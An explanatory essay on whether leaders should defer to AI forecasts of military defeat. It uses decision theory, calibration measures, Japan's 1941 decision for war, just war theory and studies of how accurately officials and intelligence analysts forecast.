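# Should leaders defer to AI forecasts of their own defeat in decisions about war?

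## Forecasts of defeat and what deferring to them means

An AI forecast of defeat is a computer system's estimate of the probability that a state will fail to achieve its aim in a war. Generals and intelligence services have long given leaders such estimates, mostly in words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce a probability for almost any political event on request, and the US armed forces already use these models for military work. How far a leader should defer to such a forecast is a question of decision theory, and also of politics because the leader has to answer for the decision.

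Suppose a leader's neighbour holds a disputed province, and the leader's army can attack in May. The leader puts the chance of victory at 70%, but the estimate from a forecasting system at the defence ministry is 20%. The neighbour has offered a settlement that would hand over part of the province without a war. The leader's choice depends on what victory, defeat and the settlement are each worth, but the two estimates are far enough apart that it may also depend on which one the leader uses.

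### What a usable forecast specifies

Neither number means much until someone defines victory and defeat. Suppose victory means holding the whole province on 31 December of the same year, and defeat means any other outcome, including a rout, a retreat, or a stalemate with half the province held. A 20% chance of victory is then an 80% forecast of defeat, and the leader's own forecast of defeat is 30%. The 80% forecast could consist of a 60% chance of stalemate and a 20% chance of military collapse, or the reverse, and a leader weighing a settlement would want to know which.

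The war aim is the item that governments most often leave vague. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month. A forecast of success in hitting targets would have looked excellent. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that almost nine months later the war had no conclusive result, despite the administration's frequent declarations of victory, and Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Objectives also shifted during the American wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. If a government can redefine its aim after the fighting starts,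 it can call almost any result a success, and nobody can judge whether the original forecast was right.

A date also makes a forecast testable. Without one, a forecaster whose prediction has failed can reply that the war is not over. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked national security officials to estimate the chance that Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Anyone could check the answer on 1 January 2023.

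The forecast must also specify the action it assumes. A conditional forecast gives a probability if a particular action is taken, such as "a 20% chance of holding the province in December if we attack in May". An unconditional forecast also depends on a guess about what the leader will choose. If the system puts the chance of an attack at 50%, and the province stays in enemy hands without one, the unconditional chance of holding it in December is half of 20%, or 10%. That figure might interest a foreign investor, but it is of little use to the leader, who needs the 20%, the chance of victory if the attack waits a year, and the chance that the enemy keeps to the settlement.

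According to a source cited by *Time* magazine and reported in La Verdad's *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok* (2026), Donald Trump asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January, celebrations followed, and Trump was impressed. Nothing in the account suggests that Grok recommended the raid. Trump's question specified an action but no war aim or date, and the reaction of crowds is a small part of what a government wants from such an operation. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) noted that nine months later Venezuelans had still not had the chance to vote in free and fair elections.

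### Calibration and the Brier score

The result of a single war cannot show whose estimate was better, because a side with a 20% chance of victory should still win one time in five. Friedman describes a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. The standard remedy is to collect many such estimates and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Well-calibrated generals win about 70% of the battles to which they gave a 70% chance. Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the record justifies, such as 90% for events that happen only two thirds of the time. Calibration is hard to check for wars because important events are rare, officials seldom use numbers, and the judgements that matter most are often secret.

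The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. For the attack in May, the scores would be:

| Forecast of victory | Score if the attack succeeds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, 70% | (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 | (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 |
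| Machine, 20% | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bottom row is the score of a forecaster with no skill, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses as a benchmark. The paper also explains that forecasters favour this kind of measure because they get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the system's best estimate is 20%, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16. Rounding down to zero would worsen that to 0.20, and reporting 70% to match the leader's view would worsen it to 0.41.

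A good Brier score can still mislead. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on questions from prediction markets, points out that when most outcomes go the same way, a constant forecast at the average frequency already does well. If 10% of the border crises in a test end in an attack, a program that forecasts 10% for every crisis gets a Brier score of 0.09. It is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a leader tell a dangerous crisis from a harmless one. A minister who is told that the ministry's system has a score of 0.09 should ask what the constant forecast would have scored on the same questions.

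### Four forms of deference

Deference means letting another's judgement replace one's own, or outweigh it by a stated amount. A government could write deference into its procedures in at least four ways, which place very different demands on the leader.

The strongest form of deference is replacement. The leader drops their own estimate of 70% and plans as though the chance of victory were the system's 20%. This makes sense if the leader has no relevant information that isn't available to the system. That condition is hard to meet, since the leader may have spoken to the enemy's envoys that morning.

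Averaging the two numbers with equal weights gives 45%, and giving the machine's number three quarters of the weight gives 32.5%. The weights should depend on how accurate the leader and the machine each are about wars. The leader has to set them before seeing the forecast, because a leader who sets them afterwards can use them to pick the answer.

A government might instead use the forecast to trigger a delay. If the forecast chance of victory is below a set level, say 30%, the government holds the order to attack for two weeks while a separate team reviews the assumptions. After the review, the leader may still believe the chance is 70% and attack, having deferred to the forecast only on timing. However, an army waiting at the border can lose the advantage of surprise, and a fixed level means that a forecast of 29% delays the attack while one of 31% does not, even though the two are nearly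 the same.

The weakest form of deference is a duty to answer the forecast. The leader must explain in writing why the 20% is wrong, or why the attack is right even if the 20% is correct, and is otherwise free to proceed. This rule only works if the forecast comes with reasons, because a leader given only "20%" has nothing to rebut. If the main reason given is that two bridges must carry all the fuel, an engineer can check that the same day. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, argues in the university's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* (2026) that predictions of conflict should support policy judgement without replacing it, and that policymakers need to see which variables matter, how they interact and where uncertainty remains, as well as a risk score.

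Under all of these arrangements, the leader still makes the decision. The probability of victory doesn't include a judgement about how many deaths the province is worth or whether the settlement is tolerable. A leader who accepts the 20% forecast may still attack, and one who believes the chance is 70% may still take the settlement. An override is a decision that goes against the forecast. A leader may make one because they disbelieve the number or because they accept it and choose to fight anyway, and these reasons need separate defences. A machine's recommendation, such as "do not attack", depends on a weighing of the outcomes as well as a probability, so a leader who defers to it hands over that weighing too.

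The international relations scholars Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, similarly distinguish deferring to a system's predictions and recommendations from delegating decision and action to it. They doubt that this distinction will hold by itself, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In their account of nuclear decisions, leaders who remain formally in charge risk merely endorsing outputs that they can neither understand nor audit. Under that pressure, a duty to answer could become a formality, and leaders would adopt the machine's estimate in place of their own without anyone having chosen that rule.

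There may also be more than one AI system. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect different agencies to develop their own systems, so a leader in a crisis could receive competing assessments or a single assessment that combines them. The 20% in the example might be the average of one system's 5% and another's 35%, in which case a leader who deferred to it would also be deferring to whoever combined the two forecasts.

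### Three decisions and two routes

In the example, a leader is deciding whether to start a war. The forecast is of what would happen if the leader attacked, and the alternative is to accept the enemy's offer. Two other decisions need different forecasts.

In deterrence, the neighbour is considering an attack, and the leader must decide whether to threaten resistance. The leader wants to know the chance of holding the territory if the attack comes. The neighbour's estimate of that chance matters just as much, since a threat of resistance works largely by making the attack look less likely to succeed or more damaging to the neighbour.

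Leaders face the choice to surrender when a war is already under way. The 20% would then be the chance that the army, by fighting on, achieves some remaining aim, such as keeping the capital. The alternative is to accept whatever terms are on offer at the time.

AI can enter all of these decisions, and Erskine and Miller identify two general routes. One is automated self-defence, in which a system calculates a response and carries it out. Their examples include automatic replies to cyber attacks and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate without anyone intending it. The other is the decision-support system, which supplies predictions or recommendations to the humans who make the final decision on whether to use force.

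The international lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) had made much the same division eight years earlier in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*. They imagined a state that fears an attack asking how much damage it would suffer by waiting, how much it would cause by striking unnecessarily, and how much the enemy would inflict in return. Each answer would be a conditional forecast. They observed that health officials routinely analyze false alarms and missed cases, and questioned whether leaders deciding on war do any analysis as detailed. They were unsure whether enough usable historical data existed to train systems to make such forecasts, and asked whether a human would be willing to overrule one of these systems.

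In the near term, AI that forecasts defeat is more likely to advise leaders than to decide for them. Automation is most attractive where a human would respond too late, as in a cyber attack that unfolds in seconds. Leaders usually have months to debate a planned offensive or a decision to seek terms. Governments have also been reluctant to automate the most serious decisions. Erskine and Miller find very little inclination anywhere to let machines decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. The agreement does not stop a president from relying heavily on a machine's predictions. International talks on military AI have focused on weapons and rarely addressed software that advises leaders about going to war.

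The supply of such software is growing too. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to provide their models to US government agencies through defence firms, and one product built on Meta's model was marketed as a way to plan military operations and understand an adversary's vulnerabilities. Erskine and Miller conclude that a more direct role for AI in decisions to use force is imminent and inevitable, though they concede that this claim remains speculative. Their main reasons are that AI is spreading through other fields and that states want to match their rivals. *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), their earlier introduction to the subject, described AI's influence on the initiation of war at the time as limited and indirect.

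Indirect influence can still be dangerous. In 2026 American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to a CNN report relayed in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report "almost started a war". A leader who relies on an analyst's report like this one may be deferring to a machine without knowing it, and a rule limited to forecasts labelled as AI-generated would not cover it.

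## When a low chance of winning is a reason not to fight

Leaders have to weigh the probability of victory against what the country would get without a war. In the example of the disputed province, suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader's country, defeat is worth 0, and the losses from fighting are 20 whatever the result. If the probability of victory is p, attacking is worth 100p − 20 on average. That is 50 at the leader's estimate of 70% and 0 at the machine's estimate of 20%.

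The neighbour's offer of part of the province is worth 30, after allowing for the risk that the neighbour breaks its word. A leader who trusts the 70% estimate should therefore attack, and one who trusts the 20% estimate should settle. Attacking and settling are equally good at a 50% chance of winning, since 100 × 0.5 − 20 = 30. A forecast changes the decision only if it moves the leader's estimate across 50%, so a drop from 52% to 48% would matter even though a larger drop from 70% to 55% would not.

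Suppose instead that the neighbour is about to invade, and the only way to avoid war is to accept an occupation in which many civilians would die. This settlement is worth −10. The threshold for fighting drops to a 10% chance of winning, so a leader who fully accepts the machine's forecast of 20% should still fight.

| Alternative to fighting | Chance of victory needed | Better choice at 70% | Better choice at 20% |
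|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement worth 30 | 50% | Fight | Settle |
| Settlement worth −10 | 10% | Fight | Fight |

The harm from fighting matters too. If it were 50 instead of 20, the attack would need an 80% chance of victory to beat the settlement worth 30, and the leader should settle even by their own estimate of the odds. A minister who disputes the forecast of victory but trusts the general staff's casualty estimate may be questioning the less important of the two.

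The choice can also depend on how the 80% chance of defeat is split between stalemate and collapse. Suppose a stalemate is worth 40 and a collapse −40. With a 60% chance of stalemate and a 20% chance of collapse, fighting is worth 16. If those two chances are swapped, fighting is worth −16, slightly worse than even the brutal settlement at −10.

### Japan's forecasts in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is probably the best-known case of a government starting a war that its own analysts expected it to lose. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 its troops occupied southern French Indochina, and the United States responded with an embargo that cut off 80% of Japan's oil. According to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), the United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China. Without a war, Japanese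 leaders faced either economic collapse or the surrender of their empire on the Asian mainland.

Two official Japanese bodies had studied a war with the Western powers. In April 1941 the cabinet's Total War Research Institute brought together about three dozen promising civil servants, officers and company employees, who then acted as a mock cabinet in a simulated war over Southeast Asia's oil. They concluded that Japan would win the early battles, lose merchant ships faster than it could replace them, and collapse in a long war that the Soviet Union would eventually join. In late August they presented this result to Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and his cabinet, including Hideki Tojo, the army minister, who would replace Konoe in October.

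According to the writer Naoki Inose, whose 1983 book made the episode famous, Tojo told the trainees that they had carried out a desk exercise and that real wars went differently. He reportedly said that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either, yet had won, and that the exercise left out the unforeseen events that decide wars. His exact words are uncertain, because Inose relied heavily on what surviving trainees remembered four decades later. The reasoning is easier to believe, because Matsumoto's *"Decisive Battle" and "Peace"*, a study of how Japan's leaders imagined the war would end, finds that they took the war with Russia as their model.

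The army had commissioned its own study. After Soviet forces defeated Japanese troops at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border, in 1939, a senior officer told Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru to set up a unit to research economic warfare, with Britain and the United States in mind. The economic historian Kuniaki Makino writes in *The Conclusions of the Akimaru Unit's Economic Research* that the unit's task was to find the enemies' weakest points and measure how long Japan could hold out. Akimaru recruited economists from rival schools. The central figure was Hiromi Arisawa, who had time for the work because his university had suspended him after his arrest in a crackdown on left-wing professors.

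Akimaru later recalled telling army leaders that the enemy's economic strength was about twenty times Japan's, and that Japan could fight for two years on its reserves but could not sustain a long war. His economists found one Anglo-American weakness, the merchant shipping that supplied Britain. Germany would have to do most of the attacking, and in their report on Germany the economists doubted that the German economy could sustain a long war either.

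The best-known story about the unit comes from Arisawa's memoirs. The army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, supposedly praised the analysis and then ordered all copies burned because its conclusion went against national policy. The surviving documents make this doubtful. One part of the report on Britain and the United States turned up in Arisawa's library after his death. Makino (2015), in *On Report on Allied Economic Capacity for War of the UK and the USA*, records finding the German report in a university library in 2013 and buying the missing second part of the Anglo-American report from a second-hand bookseller in 2014. Sugiyama may still have given the order, but if he did, it wasn't fully carried out. In a 2018 book on the economists and the war, Makino also argues that the main findings were hardly secret, since Japanese magazines were discussing the same disparity in economic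 power.

In *On the 80th anniversary of the end of the war* (2025), Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, wrote that both bodies had predicted inevitable defeat, and asked why the leaders had still plunged into a reckless war. "Inevitable" slightly overstates the forecast of the Akimaru unit, whose economists had left some room for a German success. But the leaders could tell that the odds were poor without either body's forecast. Wada points out in *Japanese Perspective of Total War* that Japan made a tenth as much steel as the United States and had enough oil in stock for about two years. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said that he could not plan the war beyond its second year. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor, warned two months before the attack, "We must not start a war with so little chance of success."

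In October, the conference of Japan's government and military command made confident forecasts about the opening campaigns and much vaguer ones about everything after them. On 15 November it approved a plan for ending the war that did not aim to defeat the United States. *Comparative Analysis of Japan and U.S. Global Strategy 1941-43*, by Hata, describes it as a plan to fight for a draw, in which Germany would defeat Britain and the Soviet Union and the Americans would lose the will to continue. Hata finds little trace of any discussion of the plan before its approval, and Wada notes that Japan had not coordinated its operations against Britain with Germany. The leaders had replaced an aim they knew was out of reach with one whose chances nobody had estimated. The useful conditional forecast would have been the probability that Washington would accept a negotiated peace by, say, the end of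 1943 if Japan attacked in December.

### A certain loss or a long gamble

Historians disagree about whether these leaders ignored the forecasts or believed them and fought anyway. Some evidence suggests they ignored the forecasts. Record describes leaders who thought the Americans soft and divided and their own people spiritually superior, beliefs that would let an officer discount any figures on steel production. But *Planning for War* (Smethurst 2020), an essay on the army's elite staff officers, concludes that these men, who had been trained to compare economies and armies, knew that Japan could not win.

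If Smethurst is right, their decision still needs an explanation. One candidate is prospect theory, an account of risky choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The naval researcher Tomonori Kobayashi applies the theory to the Japanese army in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (2025) and illustrates it with two choices. Offered $900 for certain or a 90% chance of $1,000, most people take the certain $900. Faced with losing $900 for certain or a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble. Within each choice, the two options have the same expected value, so a general aversion to risk can't explain both results.

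Prospect theory explains this with three features. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, rather than by the total they end up with. They feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, but each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, which makes a gamble look better than a certain loss. They also give small probabilities too much weight, so the 10% chance of losing nothing in the second bet feels larger than it is.

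As Makino sees it in the 2018 book, Japan in 1941 would run out of oil within two or three years if it didn't fight, and would then have to submit without a battle. If it fought, it would very probably suffer a crushing defeat, but there was a small chance that Germany would win in Europe and the Americans would make peace. On this reading, accurate forecasts may have encouraged the war, because the statistics that showed American strength also showed Japan's position getting worse every month. Nagano is said to have argued similarly that the nation might perish if it fought but would perish if it did not.

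Kobayashi argues that the certain loss was withdrawal from China rather than the loss of oil. After ten years of expansion there, a full withdrawal would have meant giving up the army's plans for a self-sufficient empire and accepting humiliation by a country that its officers resented. At an imperial conference on 5 November, Tojo said that Japan had sent a million soldiers to China, suffered more than a hundred thousand deaths and spent tens of billions of yen, and he insisted that the war there had to bear fruit. Attacking the United States could not recover any of those losses. They were a poor reason to fight if only future gains and losses count, but they may explain why withdrawal felt like such a heavy loss to Tojo.

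Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, had already tested prospect theory on transcripts of the leaders' meetings and found results consistent with it. Kobayashi objects that they treated rival institutions as a single decision-maker, and that meetings held when the negotiations were already failing can't be used to separate loss aversion from pressure within the group to agree. Kobayashi deals with part of this by studying the army alone over three decades. But the conclusion that the theory made the war an "inevitable decision" is too strong, because prospect theory describes what most people tend to choose in experiments and has no settled method for identifying a government's reference point. Some senior officers had also been able to contemplate a retreat. Kobayashi reports that in 1938 the general staff planned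 to reduce its forces in China gradually if the war there was not over by the end of 1940, but dropped the plan because commanders in the field objected.

Applying the theory to the disputed province shows roughly how much a taste for gambling can explain. Suppose the leader treats possession of the whole province, worth 100, as the reference point, so that every outcome counts as a loss. The settlement worth 30 is a certain loss of 70, victory is a loss of 20 from the fighting, and defeat is a loss of 120. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments in 1992, the threshold for attacking falls from 50% to about 39%. This is a large shift, but the machine's forecast of 20% is still well below the new threshold. At 20%, the leader would attack only if the settlement were worth less than about 15, compared with zero for a leader who went by the averages.

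The bad settlement Japan faced did not justify war in terms of expected value, because defeat was so much worse than withdrawal. As Kobayashi also points out, a defeated Japan would lose China anyway, along with a great many lives. If withdrawal is worth −10, defeat −100 and victory 100, and fighting costs 20, the chance of success has to be at least 55%. Nobody in Tokyo had grounds for an estimate that high. Prospect theory can explain part of why Japan fought anyway, and its leaders' hopes about Germany can explain another part, but neither makes the decision a good one.

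The former prime minister Mitsumasa Yonai had warned that Japan might fall into dire straits by trying to avoid a steady decline. A better forecast of defeat would probably not have helped him much, since his colleagues already expected to lose a long war. He needed a forecast of what would happen if Japan did not fight. On 5 November Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the government's planning board, argued that early victories were likely and that Japan would do better to fight than to wait until its enemies began to oppress it. A forecast of Japan's position in 1943 without a war, including the chance that Germany would be losing by then, would have tested Suzuki's argument directly.

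### When the leader's stakes differ from the country's

The gains and losses discussed so far are the country's. Leaders also have personal stakes, which can make a war attractive to them even when it is bad for almost everyone else.

Suppose the leader in the example cares only about staying in power. Winning the province would keep the leader in office, and losing the war would remove them. Accepting the settlement would leave them with only a 10% chance of surviving a revolt by angry nationalists. The leader's personal threshold for attacking is then a 10% chance of winning, while the country's is still 50%. A leader who fully believes the machine's 20% forecast will attack, because doing so doubles their chance of staying in office while soldiers and taxpayers bear the war's cost of 20.

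A leader who is losing a war may keep fighting because a lucky recovery could keep them in office. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke called this gambling for resurrection in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). In their model, citizens can't see what the leader knows about a war, so they judge by the result and remove leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages some reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who expects to be removed anyway has little reason to stop, because a worse defeat brings no further punishment. Citizens could be more forgiving, but that would give more freedom to leaders who are too fond of war.

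Hein Goemans and Mark Fey, in *Risky but Rational* (2009), extend this logic to the decision to start a war. They show how the rules by which leaders keep or lose office can make war a rational gamble for the leader even when the country would do better with peace. The leader's choice also depends on what happens after losing office. A defeated leader might face prison or death, worth −50, while one who loses power after settling can retire quietly, worth 0. Attacking with a 20% chance of winning is then worth −20 to the leader and settling is worth 10, so the same leader now prefers peace. If settling is more dangerous than losing a war, as it can be in a country where nationalists kill moderates, the leader has more reason to attack.

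Prewar Japan was such a country. Ishiba recalled in his statement that over about fifteen years ultranationalists and young officers murdered many politicians, including three serving prime ministers, all of whom had favoured international cooperation and civilian control of the army. Smethurst suggests that officers also had a career motive, because wars brought promotions they had waited years for. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest political adviser, said late in life that he had chosen to let the army lead the country into a hopeless war so that Japan could start again. Hata connects this with Kido's wish to protect the imperial institution, which led him to oppose making a member of the imperial family prime minister. Kido's account is weak evidence of what he thought in 1941, because he gave it as an old man and had helped bring about the disaster. But it shows how someone could accept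 the forecast of defeat and still have a reason to let the war begin.

More accurate forecasts can correct a leader who overestimates the army, but they give no reason to stop if the leader is gambling for political survival. Such a leader also has a reason to claim that the forecast is wrong, because no leader can say in public, "I accept the 20%, but I would lose office otherwise." A duty to answer the forecast in writing would therefore work better if leaders also had to state how much they value the available settlement and the lowest chance of winning at which they would fight. Others could then see whose gains and losses the leader had counted.

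### The just war condition of success

A decision that benefits the country can still be wrong. Under just war theory, the tradition of moral reasoning about when and how states may fight, a state may go to war only if it has a just cause and meets several other conditions, including a "reasonable prospect of success". The military ethicist Neil Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, traces this condition to the sixteenth century. The rationale is that war ruins so many innocent lives that even a state with a just cause should not start one it will probably lose.

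This part of the tradition seems best suited to a machine that produces probabilities. Renic concedes that humans have a dismal record of judging their chances in war. Governments have regularly overestimated their chances, and anger, fear and the wish for revenge have started wars that no sensible calculation supported. Experts have also underestimated a country's chances, as they did Ukraine's in 2022. But Renic argues that AI is more likely to distort these judgements than to improve them.

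Part of Renic's argument is that a machine's forecasts may be unreliable. He points out that biased data produce biased estimates, that language models invent things, and that errors in an opaque system are hard to find. There is also no common scale of success for comparing past wars. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Published rankings of military power, such as one that covers 145 countries, count equipment, money and natural resources, but Renic thinks morale, will and luck can't be measured, which makes it hard to put any percentage on victory.

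The three meanings of success in Ukraine are a good reason to ask for three forecasts, each with a date, rather than to reject forecasting. Morale and luck don't rule out a percentage either. Forecasters use probabilities because some causes are unknown, and a leader who says "we will probably win" has already estimated the same factors. We can judge how well machines make that estimate by their track record. The difficulty of comparing wars is a more serious objection, because a forecast based on past wars is less reliable the less they resemble the one being considered.

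Renic's deeper worry is that leaders would stop asking moral and political questions. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the enemy body count and gave too little attention to Vietnamese history and politics. In Libya in 2011, the military result of NATO's intervention was never in doubt, and a forecasting system would surely have predicted the quick victory that followed. But the country then disintegrated politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast. Renic concludes that success has to mean a just peace, and that no system can settle the moral and political questions of what such a peace is and how much should be sacrificed for it.

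Libya is a strong example for this argument because a forecast of military victory would have been right. A government could reduce the danger by asking for a second forecast, such as the chance that Libya would have a single functioning government three years later. But somebody would have to think of that question before the bombing started, and a high forecast chance of victory might make that less likely.

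Some people object to the condition itself, because some resistance seems justified even when it is hopeless. The Jews who rose against the Germans in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 had no prospect of defeating them, and hardly anyone thinks they acted wrongly. In *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008), Daniel Statman argues that victims who can't save their lives can still defend their honour by refusing to be passive objects of the attack. They can succeed in defending it even if they all die. In *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014), Suzanne Uniacke distinguishes resisting an attack from repelling it. A person may be justified in resisting without any chance of repelling the attacker. A government has to give more weight to the prospect of success, because it commits the lives of people for whom it is responsible. The American Catholic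 bishops took a similar view in 1983, describing the purpose of the condition as preventing irrational wars and futile resistance, but accepting that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be right.

In the example, honour adds to the value of fighting whether the country wins or loses. If the chance of repelling the invader is only 5%, fighting is worth −15 before counting honour, and occupation is worth −10. The country should still fight if honour is worth more than 5. The forecast matters, but the more honour is worth, the less the forecast can change the decision.

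The argument that honour can justify fighting despite a forecast of defeat is also dangerous. Nagano is said to have used a version of it in 1941, when he argued that a nation that perished without fighting would lose even its soul. But the United States was demanding that Japan leave countries it had invaded, so Japan was not a victim defending itself, and the leaders who appealed to its soul were risking other people's lives. The fighters in the ghetto risked mainly their own lives, and they faced murder whatever they did. A leader who appeals to honour to override a forecast of defeat should have to show that the country's position is closer to the ghetto's than to Japan's.

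This leaves a role for machine estimates in restraining reckless wars, and Renic states the case for it fairly before rejecting it. A forecasting system has no historical grievance or career to protect, and a general's presence doesn't affect its output. Its forecast will also matter most where restraint is most needed. A state that is choosing to attack usually has a tolerable alternative, so it should require a high chance of winning, and a forecast of 20% should stop it. A people facing extermination should require almost no chance of winning, so almost no forecast should make it surrender. A government could therefore treat a low forecast as a reason not to start a war without treating a high one as permission, which would also guard against another Libya.

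Officials might not keep to such a rule. Renic warns of action bias, a tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing, which software can strengthen by making approval a habit. For example, users of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza, reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. A cabinet would take longer to decide on a war, but ministers who see an 80% chance of victory may forget that the rule lets them use the forecast only as a reason not to fight.

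## How well officials and experts have predicted wars

A leader who puts the chance of victory at 70% usually relies on the instincts of a few people and on written estimates from intelligence agencies. Researchers have checked the accuracy of both, but mostly on easier questions than who will win a war.

### Officials' instincts

The largest study of officials' judgement is Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took Friedman's surveys while studying at four defence colleges. Nearly three quarters were serving military officers. Each survey listed 30 to 40 statements, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true, making 63,130 judgements in all. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world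 combined. Only about 2,500 judgements were forecasts.

When the officials gave their answers as numbers, statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their answers were so extreme that the errors outweighed the value of that knowledge. Moving every answer towards 50% would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

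The officials were also too ready to agree with whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A minister who asks the general staff for the chance of taking the whole province by December should therefore ask a different group for the chance that the enemy will still hold some of it then.

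Brief training made the officials' forecasts more accurate. Friedman had some of them, chosen at random, spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Those officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who read nothing. The improvement came almost entirely from greater caution, and even the trained officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

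These were quick survey answers, given without research or discussion. A general who has spent six months on a plan should know much more about its chances. Friedman treats the answers as a measure of intuition and argues that intuition still shapes big decisions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

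Statements that these officials rated 80% likely were true only 55% of the time. If the leader in the example is as overconfident as they were, the 70% estimate might mean a real chance of little more than 50%. The leader needs a chance above 50% to prefer attacking to the settlement, so correcting for overconfidence could remove the case for attacking even without an AI forecast.

### Written intelligence estimates

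Analysts who have time to work on a question can do far better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall rate at which the events occurred, would have scored 0.24, so the analysts' accuracy wasn't simply due to questions that nearly always had the same answer.

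The forecasts were also underconfident, especially on difficult questions and those most important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes could improve the forecasts' calibration by making them more extreme, such as by changing every 75% to 90%. The researchers suspect that analysts become more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences.

Friedman's officials should have moved their estimates towards 50%, while the Canadian analysts should have moved theirs away from it. Time and specialist knowledge probably explain much of the difference. But the analysts also chose which forecasts to put in their reports, so they could avoid questions they couldn't answer, while the officials had to answer whatever the survey asked. One of the Canadian forecasts gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Skill at forecasting whether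 a war will start may not carry over to forecasting who will win it.

American intelligence agencies have been less consistent. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined 199 of their judgements from between 1957 and 1966 about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons, and found that close to 80% were correct. The predictions that the agencies treated as certain became much more accurate over that period. According to the study's online appendix, 6 of the 14 made in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 29 of the 31 made from 1960 to 1966.

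Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, when they wrongly expected countries such as West Germany and Japan to seek the bomb. New spy satellites don't seem to explain the improvement, because they mostly photographed other countries. The agencies assessed many of the same countries every year or two, but a given pair of armies may fight only once in a generation, so a government planning a war has less chance to learn from its mistakes. The improvement also didn't extend to everything the agencies forecast. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a study of the CIA office responsible for these estimates, calls the office's predictive record "decidedly mixed".

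Most intelligence reports express probabilities in words, which makes their forecasts hard to score. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner tried to solve this by asking experienced analysts what probabilities the wording of 99 forecasts from American reports implied. According to Friedman's summary, the forecasts were overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated on the whole. The event happened in only 8 of the 24 readings that gave it a roughly 70% chance. Stastny and Lehner also found that a prediction market run inside the intelligence agencies was more accurate than the reports, but Mandel (2019) called this conclusion premature in *Too soon to tell*.

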